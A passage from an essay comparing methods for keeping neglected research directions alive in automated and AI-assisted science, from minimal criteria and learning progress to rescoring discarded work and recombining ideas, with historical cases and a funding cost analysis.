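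Lehman and Stanley's own answer was to reward novelty. But novelty search measures novelty in a space of behaviours that somebody has chosen, so it replaces a judgement about which ideas are good with one about which differences matter. Novelty search still did well when Lehman and Stanley repeated their maze experiment with behaviour spaces of more dimensions. However, maze robots that searched for variety only in the directions they faced did worse than robots that headed for the exit, so a badly chosen space can do harm. Adding descriptor spaces during the search, as HOLMES does, widens the choice, but a person still designs the procedure that adds them.

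### A minimal criterion in place of ranking

Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, did without both the score and the behaviour space. They evolved mazes and maze-solving robots together, and gave each population a single test to pass. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes the tests, which make the method work roughly as follows:

1. The program makes a changed copy of a robot or a maze.
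2. It keeps a new robot if the robot solves at least one of the current mazes.
3. It keeps a new maze if at least one of the current robots solves it.
4. Everything that passes may have offspring, and the program never ranks the candidates that pass.

A single run produced a broad range of mazes and routes through them, without any descriptor or archive of past novelty.

The difficulty of the test matters. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied it in a simulated world where a creature may reproduce only if it settles on ground that matches its colours. They ran the simulation 50 times, for up to 350,000 reproductions each. Evolution stagnated when the required match was very strict, and also when every creature could reproduce whether or not it matched. So an archive that keeps and develops everything is not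 a safe default.

A minimal criterion can be as harsh on a neglected direction as a minimum score. If an archive in 1970 had required a machine to learn at least one task from examples, networks with several layers would have passed, because the last layer could learn even when the others didn't. They would have failed if the archive had required a task that no single-layer network can learn, and a careful reader of *Perceptrons* might well have chosen that test. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses two minimal criteria. One removes language models that produce gibberish, and the other removes tasks that no current model can solve. The filter on tasks is sensible for training, but in 1965 it would have removed the task of training a second layer.

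The rule can also favour some directions without ranking them. Soros and colleagues kept a queue of 100 parents and removed the oldest whenever they needed room for a new one. In a full queue, each parent leaves one successor on average. If one direction's offspring pass the test half as often as the rest, its parents leave about half a successor each, so eight parents become four, then two, then one.

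### Scoring progress instead of performance

A search can also score each direction by how fast it is improving. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this idea, called learning progress, to work on artificial curiosity in the 1990s. Its purpose is to direct practice towards goals where practice helps, and away from goals that are too easy or currently too hard. *MAGELLAN* (2025) applies it to an agent built on a language model. The system estimates the agent's competence c at each goal i, now and at an earlier time, and takes the difference:

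LPᵢ = |cᵢ(now) − cᵢ(earlier)|

The absolute value also sends the agent back to goals at which it is getting worse. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) picks goals mostly in proportion to their learning progress and sometimes at random. With N goals and a random share ε, the chance of picking goal i is

P(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) · LPᵢ / Σ LPⱼ

This would have been ideal for direction C in the example with invented scores. If C is improving while A and B have stopped, and ε is 0.1, C gets about 93% of the turns (0.1/3 + 0.9), compared with a third if parents were chosen at random.

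Learning progress would have protected the historical directions less well. After years of failed attempts to train a second layer, multi-layer networks would have shown no measurable progress by 1970 and would have received only random turns. In the replay on handwritten digits, only SVMs improved between 1998 and 2002, so the rule would have sent most of the effort to them just before a network regained the lead. Networks would have received more effort if the rule had measured how much each method gained from more training data, since LeCun and colleagues had found that their network's error was still falling. For statistical translation, the result depends on the disputed choice of standard, because a lower error rate would not have counted as progress in insight.

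MAGELLAN also estimates progress on goals the agent has never tried, using what the language model has learned about which goals are related. This saves a lot of practice, but it could work against new methods. A new way of training several layers would probably get a low estimate because the old ways did poorly.

### Reserved trials and random trials

A direction that has stopped improving needs some trials that don't depend on its results. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* proposes that every k-th experiment should use a mechanism the agent has not yet tried, however low the agent rates its chance of success. The proposal is based on observing one agent design image-recognition networks for about ten weeks. The agent kept a change only if it beat the current best design, and it never returned to a branch it had discarded. Late in the run, it repeatedly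 noted that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but then proposed another small variation.

The first change that the agent kept accounted for about 80% of the total gain on its first dataset (21.4 of 26.9 percentage points). That change added a standard component that the starting design lacked, so the gain does little to support bold experiments. The paper suggests testing reserved trials but reports no results for them.

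If k is 10, an agent that runs 1,000 experiments uses 100 of them to test new mechanisms, but the rule doesn't give a promising failure a second trial. It also excludes anything already attempted, so in 1970 it could have led to one test of smooth hidden units but would have ruled out another attempt at the multi-layer networks Widrow had given up on.

The same paper suggests combining two ideas that failed separately. This fits the history better, since backpropagation and the digit-recognition network that set a record in 2003 each needed two ingredients at once. The difficulty is that 100 failed ideas make 4,950 pairs.

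Random allocation avoids judging the ideas. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) compares it to simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution, but less often as the search goes on. The scientific equivalent is to fund work that challenges a field's assumptions before it has shown any advantage. A lottery would protect such work from a panel's prejudices, as long as nobody removes the unpopular directions before the draw.

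But spreading random trials evenly does little for a slow direction. Suppose 5% of 1,000 trials are random and there are 50 directions. Each direction gets one random trial, but C needed nine successful trials to overtake A. If the program instead picks five directions at random and gives each ten trials, every direction has a 10% chance of a reasonable test. Mabrok also recommends stable, long-term support for radical programmes, which amounts to allocating effort in large blocks.

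### Rescoring discarded work when tools change

A low score may reflect the test conditions as much as the idea. The image-recognition agent had rejected a training method called mixup, which blends pairs of pictures, because removing it raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. When the agent moved to a larger network and a harder dataset, putting mixup back raised accuracy by 0.77 points. Two other settings also reversed. The agent had kept its old choices without checking them until people told it to retune. Differences in how the researchers ran the tests may explain some of the reversals, but the reversals are still a good reason to record the conditions of each result.

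The paper recommends repeating the most important successful tests whenever conditions change. Extending this to failures gives a rule for neglected directions:

1. Store every discarded direction with its score, its code, and the data and hardware used.
2. When a new method, dataset or machine arrives, select the stored directions that it might help.
3. Run them again and compare their new scores with those of the current incumbents.

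Between 1998 and 2003, better training on faster computers removed most of the gap between ordinary networks and SVMs in digit recognition, and rescoring the old networks would have revealed this. Rescoring would also have suited Weaver's proposal for statistical translation, which had to wait for computers and machine-readable text. It could not have helped multi-layer networks in 1970, because they needed a training method and nobody had yet applied a suitable one to networks.

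Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchStudio-Idea*, analysed 1,947 papers from machine learning conferences, including rejected submissions, and found that the rejected papers used the same 15 broad patterns of idea as the accepted ones. Their system stores the rejected papers as examples of how each pattern can go wrong. This should help it avoid old mistakes, but each warning needs a date and the conditions under which it applies. For example, a warning that neural networks with several layers can't be trained would have been true in 1970 but badly misleading in 1986.

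Storing old work is easy, since libraries already do it, but matching it to current problems is harder. Mabrok's best example is a theory of how wings produce lift, which Haithem Taha's group published in 2022. It uses a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics and covers wings without a sharp trailing edge, which the standard theory does not. Aviation pioneers could have used the same principle, but Taha found the connection only after years of studying the history of mechanics.

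### Ideas that few researchers would propose

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, try to find such connections automatically. They look for research ideas that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose:

1. A language model breaks 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method. A clustering program then groups these into 273 recurring "idea atoms".
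2. One small model learns which atoms occur together in papers. The coherence C(S) of a set of atoms S is the average log probability that this model gives to its atoms.
3. Another model compares S with the past work of 39,791 authors. Its availability A(S) is the median similarity among the closest authors, so one very versatile researcher can't make an idea count as available.
4. The program ranks all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms by

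   F(S) = (1 − β) · z(C) + β · z(−A)

   where z puts both measures on the same scale and β sets the weight given to unlikely ideas.
5. A language model turns the highest-ranked sets into proposals.

To test the method, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt it from papers published before 2025 and checked which combinations appeared in 2025 papers. They shortlisted 10,000 of about 1.1 million combinations. Of the 2,424 that appeared, 1,411 were strictly new, meaning no earlier paper had contained all three atoms.

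| Weight on unlikely ideas (β) | 2025 combinations found | Strictly new ones found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A random shortlist would have found about 21 combinations, 12 of them strictly new. The method clearly beats chance, and a moderate preference for unlikely ideas helps it find new ones. But the test counts ideas as successes if somebody published them within a year, so it is least informative about the ideas the method is meant to find.

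Human raters also scored the proposals fairly well, giving them an average of 4.03, the same as ideas from Claude Opus 4.7. Combinations chosen at random scored 3.75, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 3.68. With only ten ideas per method, these differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another. But when an agent developed the random ideas into research reports, a model judge ranked those reports last on average.

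The historical cases show that neglected ideas are not always unlikely ones. Many researchers had already worked on multi-layer networks by 1970 and neural networks by 2002, so the method would have rated both as readily available and ranked them lower. It would be more useful for finding a missing ingredient in another field, such as Linnainmaa's work on rounding errors. Even then, the corpus would have to cover that field, and the coherence model might give the combination a low score because no paper had joined the two subjects. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their system can only recombine concepts already in the literature, and that publications leave out most failed attempts.

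### Changing a problem's assumptions before solving it

A program can also look for an assumption to drop. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, turned Boden's idea of transforming a conceptual space into a procedure for language models:

1. Separate the fixed requirements of a problem from the assumptions that could change.
2. Propose alternative assumptions.
3. Keep only the changes that preserve the original task and its main difficulty while allowing substantially different solutions.
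4. Solve the problem under the new assumptions.

The procedure worked best on practical problems with few constraints. On a task about managing traffic over a one-lane bridge, human judges gave it 0.68 for creativity, compared with 0.65 for the next best method using the same language model. It did much worse on 100 scientific tasks, where it came sixth of seven methods and won 17.3% of comparisons. A method that improved hypotheses step by step without changing any assumptions won 32.7%. A judge preferred the full procedure to a version without the step that changes assumptions in only 54.2% of comparisons. The researchers found that the procedure sometimes made a useful change and then wrote a hypothesis that ignored its consequences.

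These results agree with the survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that current methods mostly combine known ideas or explore an existing space. Still, this procedure comes closest to dropping the on-off neuron, which is what multi-layer networks needed. The outcome would have depended on the first step, because a model trained on the literature of the time might have listed the on-off neuron as a fixed requirement.

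### Does AI inherit a field's habits?

Mabrok argues that AI could be naturally more open to unpopular directions, which would make special rules less necessary. In his account, science settles into frameworks that no small change can improve, even though better ones exist. Habits of thought, mathematical tools, careers and funding hold these frameworks in place. AI learns what a field knows, but it has no career to protect, no funder to please and no years of training in a single method. It might therefore take seriously an approach that physicists dismiss only because it went out of fashion in the 1970s. The recent disproofs of popular conjectures show that AI can at least go against expert opinion.

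The main reply is that careers and funding also determine what people write. ARPA funded research on symbolic AI, and the researchers published papers about it. A model trained on the literature of 1970 would learn from those papers which methods were normal, even though ARPA could not cut the model's budget.

The experiments by Artiles and colleagues support this reply. The researchers gave Claude and Gemini the same list of 273 atoms and asked each for 300 novel combinations, one at a time. Of all the pairs of atoms that either model used, 11.6% appeared in both sets, compared with a 1.3% overlap between the researchers' own method and random choice. Shared training text is a likely cause of the models' overlap, though similar training methods could also contribute.

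Some ideas also shifted toward familiar subjects during development. Two of Claude's ten tested ideas were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. After an agent refined the ideas and ran experiments, eight of the ten reports were about it. Gemini's count rose only from four to five, and none of the ten ideas from the researchers' method shifted to interpretability. The samples are small, but they suggest that an unusual direction can turn into a familiar one even after an archive has accepted it.

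Mabrok recognises the related danger that using AI mainly to speed up research within current frameworks will make them more productive and harder to leave. He is right that models have no personal stake in a method, but he underestimates how much they learn from people who had one. Models still have the advantage that their habits are easier to change than a profession's. It takes one sentence to instruct a model not to dismiss a problem just because it is unsolved, while changing how a field awards grants can take decades.

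### The rules and the three cases

The table compares the rules by the survival conditions they affect and their likely results in the three historical cases.

| Rule | Condition supplied | Condition left unmet | Multi-layer networks, 1970 | Neural networks, 2002 | Statistical translation, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal criterion | Admitted | Retained | Pass only an easy test | Pass | Passes if the test counts errors |
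| Learning progress | Developed, while improving | Developed, when stalled | Few turns | Few turns if judged by test error | Many turns if judged by errors, few if by insight |
| Reserved trials | Generated | Developed | One test of smooth units | Excluded as already tried | Excluded as already tried |
| Random blocks | Developed, with luck | Generated | Small chance | Small chance | Small chance |
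| Rescoring | Preserved over time | Generated | No help before backpropagation | Recover much of the gap | Helps if the score counts errors |
| Unlikely combinations | Generated | Retained | Ranked low as familiar | Ranked low as familiar | Possible if the corpus includes information theory |
| Changed assumptions | Generated | Admitted | Could drop the on-off neuron | Little help | Could drop the need for grammar rules |

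None of the rules makes a descriptor better at distinguishing a direction from its rivals. A minimal criterion avoids this problem because it has no cells, but the other rules still require a way to tell directions apart, at least to decide what counts as new or already tried.

The rules can compensate for one another. In 1970, changing assumptions could have produced smooth units, and a block of random trials could have given someone time to work out how to train them. But if each rule had an independent 10% chance of doing its part, both would succeed only 1% of the time.

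### What it costs to keep 100 directions

Suppose that a field spends $1 billion a year on research and sets aside 1% of it to keep 100 neglected directions going for 20 years. Each direction gets $100,000 a year, and the whole programme costs $200 million. If p is the chance that a direction succeeds because of this support and V is the value of a success, the programme breaks even when

100 · p · V = $200 million, or p · V = $2 million

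| Chance per direction | Chance of at least one success | Value each success needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | $200 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | $20 billion |

V should include only the value the programme adds. Many directions would have succeeded eventually without it, so the benefit is often that they succeed sooner. If a discovery is worth $1 billion a year and the programme brings it forward by five years, V is $5 billion, and the programme pays for itself if each direction has at least a 1 in 2,500 chance of success.

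The values required to pass the test rise by about a third if the money could have earned 3% a year and the successes come only at the end. They triple if ordinary research returns $3 for every dollar spent, because the programme has to do better than the research it replaces.

For an automated system, storage is nearly free and the main cost is running experiments. One percent of 100,000 runs a year would give each of the 100 directions ten runs a year, or 200 over 20 years. That total is slightly more than the 179 runs that Heuresis gave each strategy in each area of research.

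Famous successes are a poor guide to p. Suppose that 1,000 neglected directions include five that eventually succeed, and that historians write about those five and five memorable failures. A reader of the histories would put the chance of success at 50%, when it is 0.5%. For the programme to break even, each success would need to be worth $4 million at 50%, but $400 million at 0.5%. Readers would also overestimate V from famous cases, because people remember the largest successes best. Neural networks would have repaid such a programme many times over, but a funder in 1970 would have been choosing among directions that are now mostly forgotten.
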